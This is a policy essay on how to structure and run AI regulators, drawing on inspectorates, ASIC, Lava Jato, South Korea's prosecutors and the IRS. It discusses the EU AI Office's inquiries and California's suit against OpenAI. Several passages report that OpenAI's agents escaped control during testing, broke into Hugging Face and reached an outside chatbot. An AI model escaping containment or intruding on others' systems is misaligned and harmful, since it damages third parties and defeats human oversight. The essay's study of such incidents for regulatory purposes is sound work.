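The independent agencies in Lewis's data may have had powerful supporters who both won them their independence and helped them last. He controlled for the kind of work an agency did and some of the politics at its creation, but he had no direct measure of its support. The effect of fixed terms was also statistically weak, and his data end in 1997, when presidents mostly respected those terms.

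Survival is also a poor measure of whether an agency does its job. The CFPB of December 2026, for example, counts as surviving under Lewis's definition. Drafters of a law for an AI regulator should decide in advance how to measure its performance, such as by the number of model evaluations it completes each year, and require it to publish the figure.

### Who examines complaints

An inspectorate is an independent office that examines complaints about an enforcement body. It offers a way to correct the body without giving a politician control over its cases. Two Australian anti-corruption commissions show how this works when such a body does too much or too little.

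New South Wales set up its Independent Commission Against Corruption in the late 1980s. It can compel testimony, hold public hearings and publish findings that someone acted corruptly, but it cannot convict anyone. In 2014 it began investigating whether Margaret Cunneen, a senior prosecutor, had told her son's girlfriend to delay a breath test after a car crash by faking chest pains. A later blood test found no alcohol.

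Cunneen went to court before the public hearing began. In April 2015 the High Court, Australia's highest, ruled four to one that the commission had exceeded its powers. The commission could investigate private conduct that might "adversely affect" official work. The court said this covered conduct that could lead an official to act improperly, such as a bribe, but not conduct that only misled an honest official.

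The ruling threatened many of the commission's earlier findings, including some about corrupt mining licences. Within weeks the state parliament passed a law validating its past work. After an expert review, parliament also let the commission investigate some serious frauds on the government by outsiders, but limited findings of corruption to serious cases. These changes left the commission with clearer powers that were not much narrower than before the ruling.

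The commission's inspector, a retired judge named David Levine, examined what the court had not, and reported in December 2015 that the investigation of Cunneen had been unreasonable and oppressive. The commission disputed this. Levine later recommended ending all its public hearings, a general restriction that would also have stopped the kind of hearings that had exposed real corruption. Parliament instead replaced the single commissioner with three, and required the chief commissioner and at least one other to agree before any public hearing. Parliament was right to use the inspector's evidence without adopting his remedy, because an inspector who spends years reading complaints about a body sees little of what it does well.

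The national commission opened in July 2023. That month a royal commission sent it the names of six people involved in Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The head of the new commission, Paul Brereton, declared that he knew one of the six and left a deputy to decide whether to investigate. In June 2024 the commission announced that it would not investigate any of them.

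Hundreds of people complained to its inspector, Gail Furness. She obtained the internal records and found that Brereton had stayed involved by attending the meeting, contributing to the discussion and helping to shape the public explanation. In October 2024 she concluded that this was officer misconduct, which under the law can include an honest mistake. She did not accuse him of dishonesty. Furness could only recommend a new decision, but the commission agreed and brought in a former High Court judge. In February 2025 it announced that it would investigate all six.

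Without an inspector, the complainants would have had little chance, because they had not seen the records and probably had no right to sue. Furness had to decide only whether the commission had decided fairly, not whether the six were corrupt. An AI regulator's inspector should have the same powers to read all the regulator's records and to examine a refusal to act. Otherwise only the companies under investigation will be able to complain effectively, and the inspectorate will push the regulator to do less.

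Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside US federal departments, are in a weaker position. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress would do better to give the task of watching an AI regulator to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and whose head a president cannot dismiss. GAO would need technical experts and secure access to test results.

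### Who should lead an AI regulator

The AI Office's director is a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another post, and the Commission decides on fines. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. This protects the office against pressure from member states such as France or Germany, but less against bargaining inside the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. The AI Office could face the same pressure in a case involving OpenAI.

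Making the office a separate agency would need new legislation, and EU law limits how much discretion such agencies can have. A simpler reform would require the Commission to record any request from outside the office to delay or change a case, and to show those records to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies. Much like Furness, the Ombudsman can inspect Commission files and publish criticism but can't overturn a decision.

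Congress is considering an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, with a Senate-confirmed head. Confirmation would screen out some bad candidates, but after *Slaughter* it would not stop a president from dismissing a good head. A president who disliked the office could also leave the post empty. The CFPB had only acting directors from early 2025 until at least the autumn of 2026. The law should name a career official to take over automatically during a vacancy, and require the president to send Congress written reasons for any dismissal. The requirement to give reasons would probably survive a court challenge, because the president could still dismiss the head.

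The Commerce Department is also an awkward place for the office because it promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress to split it in 1974. If Congress keeps the office in the department for the department's technical staff, it should at least bar the officials who promote AI exports from supervising the office.

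The White House's Super Intelligence Force has even less independence, since Trump alone can abolish it and its head, Clayton, is also his intelligence chief. This suits a temporary body that only makes recommendations, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement because a future president could shut it down and an intelligence chief has reasons to keep the evidence secret.

States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is elected, and the governor cannot dismiss him.

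### Staff and money

The AI Office has 145 staff, which is a small number for its work. The CFPB had more than seven times as many even after its cuts, although it supervises far more companies. The number of people who can test a model matters more than the total, and only a fraction of the staff work in the evaluation unit. The Commission recruited many of its technical specialists on temporary contracts, normally limited to six years. Staff who expect to need a job at an AI company soon may hesitate to annoy one. Permanent posts and higher pay for a few dozen evaluators would cost little compared with the fines at stake.

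Annual budgets let legislators correct a regulator quickly, but also let them punish it for bringing a good case. Congress briefly shut down the FTC in 1980 by letting its funding lapse. Permanent funding avoids that threat, though legislators can still cut it permanently. Charging companies fees spares taxpayers, but there are few frontier developers. If five of them each paid a fifth of the budget, a regulator that drove one out of the market would lose 20% of its income, unless the law made the others pay the difference.

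As a reasonable compromise, Congress could set the US office's budget for three or four years at a time and fix its fees by a formula in the law. The law should require the office to spend a minimum share of its budget on testing models, so that a hostile head could not defund that work the way Vought tried to defund the CFPB. To prevent another investigation like Barrett's, somebody outside the team should have to approve extra money for any very large investigation and publish the reasons.

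### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause helps a law's opponents, because the law expires if the legislature does nothing. If the independent counsel law had been permanent, its opponents would have had to pass a repeal and get the president to sign it.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft put a three-year limit on its override of state AI laws. Companies wanted that override and would have had to return to Congress to renew it. States would have regained their powers if Congress had failed to agree, so the limit gave the industry a reason to support workable federal rules.

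A three-year sunset on the regulator itself would do the opposite. Suppose Congress created the Commerce office in mid-2027. The office might spend its first year hiring and finish its first serious case in 2029, a few months before Congress had to vote on its survival. Companies under investigation could stall and hope that the office would close, and its best staff would start looking for other jobs.

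Legislators could instead make the office permanent and put expiry dates on its most dangerous powers, such as emergency orders, and on technical details that go out of date, such as computing thresholds. A year before each power expired, GAO could report on how the office had used it. Legislators should also specify in the law what happens to open cases when a power expires, because Barrett's investigation went on for more than six years after the independent counsel law lapsed.

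## Choosing, announcing and running large cases

Companies don't know how strict a new regulator intends to be, so they judge by its first few cases. If it lets the first offender off with a promise to do better, the next company will spend less on obeying the rules. If it brings a huge case and loses, companies learn which of its threats they can ignore, and its critics can cite the ruling against it.

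Critics called Australia's securities regulator too timid in 2018 and too ambitious by 2020. Prosecutors in Brazil and South Korea won many of their largest cases, but because of how they ran those cases, the Brazilians later lost many of their convictions and the South Koreans lost their office.

### Australia and "why not litigate?"

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices banks, insurers and financial advisers. In 2018 a royal commission led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne heard that banks had charged customers for advice they never received, and had sometimes kept charging them after they died. Hayne found that when ASIC discovered misconduct, it usually first asked how it could reach an agreement with the bank. Over ten years, its infringement notices, a kind of on-the-spot fine, had cost the major banks less than A$1.3 million in total, while the banks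 were earning around A$30 billion a year.

Hayne said ASIC should start by asking whether a court ought to decide the consequences of a breach. In October 2018 ASIC adopted the slogan "why not litigate?". Officials who believed they could prove a serious breach had to either sue or explain why a court case would be against the public interest.

People came to associate the slogan with a case that predated it. In March 2017 ASIC had sued the bank Westpac over about 260,000 home loans. The law required lenders to assess whether borrowers could afford their repayments, and Westpac's software had used a statistical benchmark for living costs instead of the expenses customers declared. For example, if a couple said they spent A$4,000 a month and the benchmark was A$3,000, the software used A$3,000.

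ASIC and the bank agreed to settle for a penalty of A$35 million in September 2018, but the judge, Nye Perram, refused to approve it because the two sides still disagreed about what the law required. ASIC then had to prove its reading at trial, and it lost in August 2019. Perram held that the law let the bank decide how to make the assessment. He added that a customer who dines on wagyu beef and fine shiraz every day can eat more cheaply to pay for a house. An appeal court agreed with him by two votes to one in June 2020.

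The defeat is therefore poor evidence that "why not litigate?" produced reckless cases, and one appeal judge agreed with ASIC. ASIC's mistake was to make a case about 260,000 loans depend on one disputed reading of the law. Under that reading, it had little need to show that any particular borrower couldn't afford their loan. The whole case failed when a judge rejected the reading.

In September 2020 the government proposed to abolish most of the lending duties that ASIC had been trying to enforce, but the bill never passed. A month later the auditor-general questioned ASIC's payments for its chairman's tax advice and its deputy chairman's housing. The deputy resigned, and the chairman also left, although a review cleared him of misconduct. In August 2021 the government issued a new statement of expectations, in which it asked ASIC to support the economic recovery from the pandemic. ASIC's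 reply left out the phrase "why not litigate?", and its new chairman, Joe Longo, described court cases as one tool among several.

ASIC's loss to Westpac, the pandemic, the expenses affair and the change of leaders all came within about two years, so nobody can say how much the loss contributed. The statement of expectations did not remove any of ASIC's legal powers. In April 2022 a court ordered Westpac to pay A$113 million in six other ASIC cases, including one over fees charged to more than 11,000 dead customers. Westpac had admitted the breaches. A regulator can evidently recover from losing a famous case, particularly if its next cases are easy to understand.

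### Whether to name companies under investigation

A regulator also has to decide when to tell the public about a case. In February 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to name companies when it opened an investigation, if it judged this to be in the public interest. At the time it named them only in exceptional circumstances. Under the proposed test, officials would have considered whether an announcement might protect customers, bring witnesses forward, deter other companies or calm public concern. The FCA would normally have given the company one working day's notice.

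The FCA had a reasonable argument, because its investigations often took years and customers and competitors might learn about a harmful practice long after it began. But it closed many investigations without action, and a bank can lose customers and investors on the day the FCA announces an investigation, even if it later turns out to be groundless. The proposed test did not require officials to consider the damage to the company, and the FCA had not published a cost-benefit analysis.

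Trade associations objected jointly, Chancellor Jeremy Hunt urged the FCA to reconsider, and a House of Lords committee questioned it for months. In November 2024 the FCA offered to give companies ten working days' notice and to consider the harm to them. Few critics were satisfied, and in March 2025 the FCA withdrew the public-interest test. It kept some smaller changes, so it can now confirm an investigation that the company has already made public, warn customers about firms that may be operating illegally, and describe its investigations without naming anyone.

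The FCA was restricted before it could use the power, so no scandal had occurred. Most of the pressure came from the companies it might have named, which is a reason to be cautious about their predictions. But the dispute took only a year, and naming a healthy bank and starting a run on it might have done the FCA much more harm. An AI regulator that wants to publicise its investigations would benefit from first consulting on a written test for when to do so.

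### How Lava Jato won its cases

Lava Jato ("car wash") began in March 2014 as a money-laundering investigation in the Brazilian city of Curitiba. Police found that a black-market money dealer had bought a Range Rover for Paulo Roberto Costa, a former director of the state oil company, Petrobras. Costa agreed to talk. He and later witnesses described how construction companies had shared out Petrobras contracts, overcharged for the work, and passed a percentage to Petrobras managers and the political parties that had appointed them.

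In August 2013, soon after mass protests over corruption and poor public services, Brazil adopted a law that offered suspects much lighter sentences if they gave evidence against others. The task force combined these plea deals with pre-trial detention, which had no fixed time limit. The judge, Sergio Moro, would jail an executive before trial, colleagues who feared they were next would make deals, and their evidence would support the next round of arrests. Defence lawyers called this extortion, but the prosecutors replied that most of the people who made deals were free when they did so.

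By the prosecution service's own count, the Curitiba task force had done the following by February 2021:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Search warrants | 1,450 |
| Orders to bring someone in for questioning by force | 211 |
| Arrests before trial (temporary or without a fixed limit) | 295 |
| Plea deals | 209 |
| People charged | 533 |
| People convicted, before later annulments | 174 |
| Money already returned | R$4.3 billion |

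These were remarkable results in a country that had seldom jailed rich or powerful people for corruption. In December 2016 the construction company Odebrecht admitted paying about $788 million in bribes in twelve countries and settled with Brazil, the United States and Switzerland for about $2.6 billion.

Some of the overreach happened in public. In March 2016 Moro had police take former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva from his home for questioning, although Lula had not refused to attend. Courts still allowed this at the time, so it was disproportionate more than unlawful. The Supreme Court banned the practice in 2018. Less than two weeks after the questioning, Moro released a recording of a phone call between Lula and President Dilma Rousseff. Police had recorded the call after Moro ordered the tapping to stop, and a Supreme Court justice ruled the recording invalid. When the lead prosecutor,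 Deltan Dallagnol, announced a charge concerning a seaside flat in September 2016, he showed the press a slide with Lula's name in the middle and fourteen circles of accusations pointing at it.

Moro convicted Lula in July 2017 of accepting the flat from a construction company. An appeal court raised the sentence to just over twelve years, and Lula went to prison in April 2018, when he was leading the polls for that year's presidential election. Electoral judges barred him from running. Jair Bolsonaro won and made Moro his justice minister.

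### The leaked messages and the end of the task force

In June 2019 the news site The Intercept Brasil began publishing messages a hacker had taken from Dallagnol's phone. In the messages, Moro gave the prosecutors a tip about a possible witness, suggested changing the order of planned operations, and asked if it hadn't been a long time since the last one. He also suggested that they answer Lula's lawyers in the press. Days before charging Lula, Dallagnol had worried that the evidence connecting the flat to Petrobras was weak.

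Moro and the prosecutors said that they could not confirm the messages were genuine, and that the hacker might have altered them. They also said that judges and lawyers in Brazil often talk informally, that Moro had rejected some of their requests and acquitted Lula on one charge, and that appeal judges had reviewed the evidence and upheld the conviction. Some of these points have merit. The bribes were real, since companies confessed to them and paid back billions. But informal contact is fair only if both sides have it, and Lula's lawyers had no comparable exchanges with Moro about which operation to run next.

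Several restrictions followed, some much better matched to the abuse than others. A law of September 2019 made it a crime for officials to misuse their powers in certain ways, such as opening an investigation without any sign of an offence or declaring a suspect guilty before charging him. It applies only to officials who act to harm someone, to benefit themselves or others, or on a whim, and it exempts honest disagreements about what the law means. A second law, in December, required one judge to oversee the investigation and another to try the case. This directly addressed the problem with Moro, but the Supreme Court suspended the rule until 2023.

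In February 2021 the attorney general, Augusto Aras, closed the Curitiba task force and moved some of its members to a permanent unit. In March a Supreme Court justice annulled Lula's convictions because his cases were not closely enough connected to Petrobras for a Curitiba court to hear them. Dallagnol had worried about a similar weakness. Two weeks later a panel of the court ruled by three votes to two that Moro had been biased in the case about the flat. The majority said his public conduct was enough to prove it without the messages. No court acquitted Lula, but the time limit for prosecuting the case about the flat expired before another court could retry it. He won the presidency in 2022.

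Supporters of Lava Jato say, with good evidence, that politicians used the scandal to protect themselves. The Senate had approved an earlier version of the abuse-of-authority law in 2017, when many senators were under investigation and two years before the leak. In a 2016 recording, Senator Romero Jucá said a change of government was needed to "stop the bleeding". He later claimed he had been talking about the economy. Bolsonaro, whose son was under investigation, chose Aras from outside the prosecutors' shortlist and boasted in 2020 that he had ended Lava Jato.

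But self-interested politicians need grounds for an attack. The judges who ruled against Moro cited things he had actually done, and the prosecutors could have avoided the dispute over jurisdiction by sending the flat case to another court. In 2023 a single justice, Dias Toffoli, went much further and voided the evidence from Odebrecht's settlement in every case. That helped people whose guilt had nothing to do with Lula or the leaked conversations.

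AI regulators may offer lower fines to companies that report their own incidents or give evidence about a rival. A company offered a lower fine has a reason to tell officials what they hope to hear, so regulators should check its account against logs or tests. Regulators should also record every conversation between the case team and the people who will decide the case, and let the company see the record.

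### South Korea abolishes its prosecution office

Korean prosecutors gained control of the police under Japanese colonial rule. When South Korea wrote its own criminal procedure law in 1954, legislators left the prosecutors in charge because they feared the police more. Some of them thought the country should eventually separate investigation from prosecution, but it didn't. Prosecutors could investigate anyone and direct the police. Only they could bring charges, and they could decline to do so even when the evidence was strong.

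South Korean prosecutors mostly handled ordinary crime, but politicians cared about the big cases. The prosecutors investigated one former president after another, usually after a rival had taken office. One of them, Roh Moo-hyun, killed himself in 2009 during a bribery investigation, after weeks of damaging leaks to the press, and many liberals blamed the prosecutors for his death.

President Moon Jae-in's party tried partial restrictions first. It set up a separate office to handle corruption by senior officials in 2021, and in 2022 it limited prosecutors' own investigations mainly to corruption and economic crime. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, had been the country's top prosecutor, and his government used a decree to widen the range of crimes prosecutors could investigate again.

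Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and was removed from office for it. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, had been a defendant in several cases that prosecutors brought while Yoon was president. On 26 September 2025 the National Assembly voted 174 to 1 to abolish the Prosecutors' Office, with the main opposition party boycotting the vote. Two bodies replaced it in October 2026. A Public Prosecution Office under the justice ministry decides whom to charge and argues cases in court. A Serious Crimes Investigation Agency under the interior ministry investigates corruption, major economic crime and some other offences.

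The opposition called this revenge, and Lee did have a personal reason to dislike the prosecutors. But reformers had wanted the separation for decades, and England made a similar change when it took prosecutions away from Customs. One risk is that prosecutors who cannot investigate may miss what the investigators left out of the file. Another is that the interior ministry now oversees both the new agency and the police. It will take several years of cases to find out whether the new arrangement works better.

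### What the AI Office has done so far

In July researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use their AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Nobody has tested that prediction, and ASIC's reputation changed twice in about three years. Touzet's stronger argument is that the AI Office has only about 35 people working on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, without waiting for a visible disaster.

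The office began with the mildest of its formal powers, the request for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the first requests on 24 August. Commissioner Virkkunen announced them the following weekend. Mätzler says the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The Commission didn't name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so the announcement didn't harm any company before officials had read its answers.

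That discretion was harder to keep up once the office asked about the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the office had found them insufficient. In November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that even the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

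The AI Office has behaved sensibly so far, but that is easy while it is only asking questions. The Commission will face a difficult choice if it opens formal proceedings. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. If the Commission proceeds only against OpenAI and Anthropic, it should explain why their conduct was worse. Those two companies published a good deal about their own failures, so singling them out without an explanation will teach others to disclose less.

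The Commission also has to choose a legal theory. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This could be a better basis for a case than the break-in alone, but the Commission would still have to connect the failure to a duty that applied at the time. Its case would be stronger if an incident damaged an organisation in the EU or involved a model already on sale there.

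### California's suit against OpenAI

California has moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, and sued on 16 November. Bonta claimed that the Hugging Face incident was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims, neither of which relies on the state's AI safety law. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order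 changes, take away profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could ask the court to count every misled customer as a separate violation, for a far larger total. A court order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either amount.

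AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta telling reporters that the break-in was "only one of 80 known incidents". These were cases in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests, not 80 successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 public by the time of the suit. The gap between 27 and more than 80 may be Bonta's most useful fact if he can show that OpenAI's public statements gave a false impression. The gap alone would not be enough, because a company doesn't always have a duty to publish what it tells an investigator.

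A later incident might be easier to present as carelessness. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta, an elected Democrat, could benefit from the publicity, but Republican officials have pursued OpenAI as well. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent the company a letter about the break-in on behalf of several states in August. Action News Jax reported that Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm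 to ChatGPT users, in what he called the first such suit by a state. Interest from both parties makes it less likely that California invented the problem for political reasons, though it does not strengthen the nuisance claim in law.

No court has ruled on any of it. A victory for Bonta would let states police AI testing with laws written long before AI agents existed. If his legal theory fails, the defeat could resemble ASIC's loss to Westpac, although making two separate claims gives him some protection. The claim about misleading statements looks safer because courts often decide such cases.

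### The FTC's inquiry and the Rytr order

The FTC's investigation into AI safety is confidential but has become public. The New York Post reported it first, and a senior FTC official confirmed it to ABC News on 30 September, when formal demands for information were still only a possibility (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had sent the demands.

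The FTC has not accused either company of a particular offence, so outsiders can judge how news of the investigations came out but not whether the FTC's suspicions are reasonable. An unnamed American official confirmed the two companies' names to a journalist, whereas Britain's FCA spent a year arguing over a written test for naming companies before dropping it. If the FTC wants to announce investigations, it should do so openly and give its reasons.

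The FTC's last attempt to make an example of AI companies lasted about a year. In September 2024 it announced cases against five of them in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* points out that three were fairly traditional cases about deceptive business opportunities. The case against Rytr was bolder. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, including specifics the user had never supplied. The FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive shoppers, but did not allege that anyone had posted one of the reviews. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two, and the final order banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

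One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. In July President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only commissioners (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). They said the original complaint had not described a breach of the law. Alston & Bird reported that Rytr agreed to the change, so no court ruled on whether the complaint was valid.

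Political control had changed before the FTC set the order aside. But the case was also weak in the way the dissenters had said, because the order banned a whole service over what customers might do with it. Another case from the same sweep helps to separate the two explanations. The FTC had accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of claiming abilities it had never tested. Commissioners of both parties supported that case unanimously, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025, with Ferguson in the chair. Two cases cannot prove much, but the survival of the one about a false claim suggests that the change of leaders was not the only reason the FTC dropped the one about possible misuse.

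Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. If so, the FTC will struggle to use its power over unfair practices against AI laboratories whose agents have mostly harmed other companies. It would have a stronger case if it found that a laboratory had lied to its customers about safety.

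### How to choose the first cases

A good early case rests on a rule whose meaning most lawyers agree about. Westpac and Rytr both support this, as do Lula's convictions, which were annulled over jurisdiction. A regulator sometimes has to test a doubtful rule, because otherwise its meaning will stay unclear. It can do that in a small case, and ask the court to settle the legal question before the regulator spends two years gathering evidence.

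It also helps if the regulator can point to a specific person or organisation that the conduct harmed, or to a false statement. ASIC's case about fees charged to dead customers needed no explanation. The evidence for this is less conclusive, since regulators write about their successes and may choose the ones that make good stories. Identifying victims is also harder for an AI regulator, because the worst harms haven't happened yet and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of preventing them. The regulator can still require proof of something concrete before bringing a case, such as a company's failure to run a safety test it had promised.

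Before opening a large case, officials should ask whether their political opponents would have opened it too. The case against DoNotPay passes this test, but the one against Rytr does not. The regulator could have two people with different views read the file and write down their objections. It should also record how it treated other companies that did similar things. With such a record, California could easily answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

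The combination of cases matters as well. Suppose the AI Office opens with one ambitious case that it has a 50% chance of losing. If it also brings two simple cases, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of losing all three is 0.5%, assuming the outcomes are independent. But if all three required a court to accept that the AI Act covers testing, they might well be won or lost together.

These are some of the cases the office could bring, if its inquiries turned up the facts:

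| Possible case | Is the rule clear? | What the Commission would have to prove | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company published no summary of its training data | Yes | That the summary is missing | The case looks petty beside the break-ins |
| A company gave a false answer to a formal request | Yes | What the true answer was | Logs may be incomplete |
| A company poorly assessed the risk of escape for a model on sale in the EU | Mostly | What a competent assessment would have included | Experts disagree about the standard |
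| A model still in testing broke into another organisation | No | That the Act applied at all | A court rejects the whole case |

Bringing only cases of the first kind would be a mistake. The FTC's critics in 1969 and Hayne in 2018 both objected to regulators that went easy on powerful companies. The third kind seems best for a first large case, because it concerns the danger the public cares about and the Commission could appoint experts to say what a careful company would have done. A false answer would be worth pursuing whenever the office found one, because every later investigation depends on companies telling the truth.

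Finally, a large case needs somebody who can end it. Lava Jato ran for nearly seven years, and each success created pressure for another. By January 2019 the prosecutors had agreed that a new private foundation would spend about half of a R$2.5 billion payment from Petrobras on anti-corruption work and other projects, a plan the Supreme Court later suspended. The American independent counsels had no natural stopping point either. An AI regulator could have an official from outside the team review each large case every six months, with the power to narrow or end it. The official should ask what the team has learned since the last review, and whether it would open the case today.

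## Correcting abuse without disabling the regulator

Even a well-run regulator will sometimes misuse a power, and someone must then decide how far to restrict it. After Senate hearings in 1997 and 1998, Congress required the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to fire employees for any of ten kinds of misconduct, and the agency nearly stopped seizing property. In October 2014, after reviewing its seizures of bank accounts, the IRS gave up one kind of seizure and kept the rest of its powers. The 2014 correction worked better than the earlier one, probably because it dealt with a single practice that investigators could check.

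### The hearings and what auditors later found

In September 1997 taxpayers told the Senate Finance Committee about years of mistaken demands, and IRS employees testified from behind a screen about pressure to collect money. The acting commissioner apologised and promised to stop ranking district offices by how much they collected. At further hearings in spring 1998, employees accused managers of cancelling large companies' debts to advance their own careers, and of using criminal investigations to punish particular taxpayers. Congress then passed the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act with only ten votes against it across both chambers, and President Clinton signed it on 22 July 1998.

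GAO, Congress's auditor, finished checking the employees' claims ten months later. Its *Tax Administration* (1999) found no evidence that managers had improperly reduced taxes in the eight cases the witnesses cited. A confidential companion report became public in April 2000. GAO concluded that officials had reasonable grounds for the criminal investigations and that the accusers had not known all the circumstances (Saldarini, 2000, *Report finds no evidence for claims of IRS misconduct*).

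However, The American Prospect quotes GAO as acknowledging that the witnesses had some of the facts right. GAO could not tell how often the IRS retaliated against taxpayers, because the IRS kept such poor records. The IRS had cleared or closed without action 73% of misconduct cases against senior executives, compared with 26% of those against lower-level staff. GAO warned that the two groups' offences differed, so the gap does not prove favouritism. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Roth Statement on GAO Report*, chairman William Roth defended the hearings and argued that real reform depended on the IRS keeping better records.

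### What the 1998 Act changed

The Act gave taxpayers the right to a hearing before a levy, which is when the IRS takes money from someone's bank account or wages. Since January 1999 the agency has normally had to give 30 days' notice of its first levy for a debt. If the taxpayer asks for a hearing in that time, the levy usually has to wait. An appeals officer who has not worked on the case checks that the IRS followed the rules, considers alternatives, and decides whether the levy is more intrusive than necessary. The taxpayer can then go to court. Suppose a plumber owes $8,000 and could pay $400 a month. At a hearing she can propose instalments. If the IRS emptied her account instead, she couldn't buy materials and might stop earning.

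The IRS also now needs a judge's approval to seize somebody's main home, much as British councils need a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance.

Section 1203 of the Act was aimed at employees. It required the IRS to fire anyone who committed one of ten acts, unless the commissioner personally chose a lighter penalty. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) counted the cases from July 1998 to September 2002:

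| Misconduct | Allegations | Confirmed | Employees fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules to harass or retaliate against someone | 1,729 | 6 | 1 |
| Violating constitutional or civil rights | 291 | 1 | 0 |
| Threatening an audit for personal gain | 88 | 12 | 4 |
| Falsifying or destroying documents to hide mistakes | 81 | 10 | 3 |
| Lying under oath | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Seizing property without the required approval | 16 | 0 | 0 |
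| Assault or battery | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Misusing tax secrecy to hide information from Congress | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Filing one's own tax return late | 1,042 | 345 | 55 |
| Understating one's own tax | 686 | 43 | 7 |

Section 1203 therefore mostly caught employees who filed their own tax returns late, whom IRS computers could easily find. Investigators confirmed very few harassment complaints, but some of the others may also have been true, because investigators had to prove that an employee broke a rule in order to harass somebody. Across all ten categories, another 800 allegations involved misconduct that section 1203 did not cover.

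A false accusation could still be frightening. The IRS took over 200 days on average to investigate one, and the inspector general took over 300. When GAO surveyed front-line staff in 2002, at least two-thirds said they feared an allegation. Half had no confidence that they would escape discipline for an honest mistake. Of those who collected debts, 67% said section 1203 had made them less likely to recommend a seizure.

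### Enforcement before and after

These figures come from the IRS's enforcement tables. A lien is a public claim on a debtor's property, while a seizure takes the property itself, such as a car or a shop's equipment.

| Fiscal year | Levies | Liens | Seizures | Audits of individuals | Enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3,108,926 | 750,225 | 10,449 | 1,941,546 | 26,333 |
| 1997 | 3,659,417 | 543,613 | 10,090 | 1,519,243 | 25,169 |
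| 1998 | 2,503,409 | 382,755 | 2,307 | 1,192,780 | 23,539 |
| 1999 | 504,403 | 167,867 | 161 | 1,100,273 | 22,437 |
| 2000 | 219,778 | 287,517 | 74 | 617,765 | 20,815 |
| 2001 | 674,080 | 426,166 | 234 | 731,756 | 20,250 |
| 2003 | 1,680,844 | 503,200 | 399 | 849,296 | 19,629 |

Seizures fell by 77% in fiscal 1998, which began a week after the first hearings and ended ten weeks after Clinton signed the Act. The hearings and the agency's reaction to them probably explain most of that fall, because the law came too late in the year to have caused it. Staff losses explain little of the decline to 74 seizures in 2000. In 1997 the IRS had 7,333 revenue officers, the employees who visit debtors, and made about 1.4 seizures per officer. At that rate, the 5,536 officers it had in 2000 would have made about 7,600 seizures.

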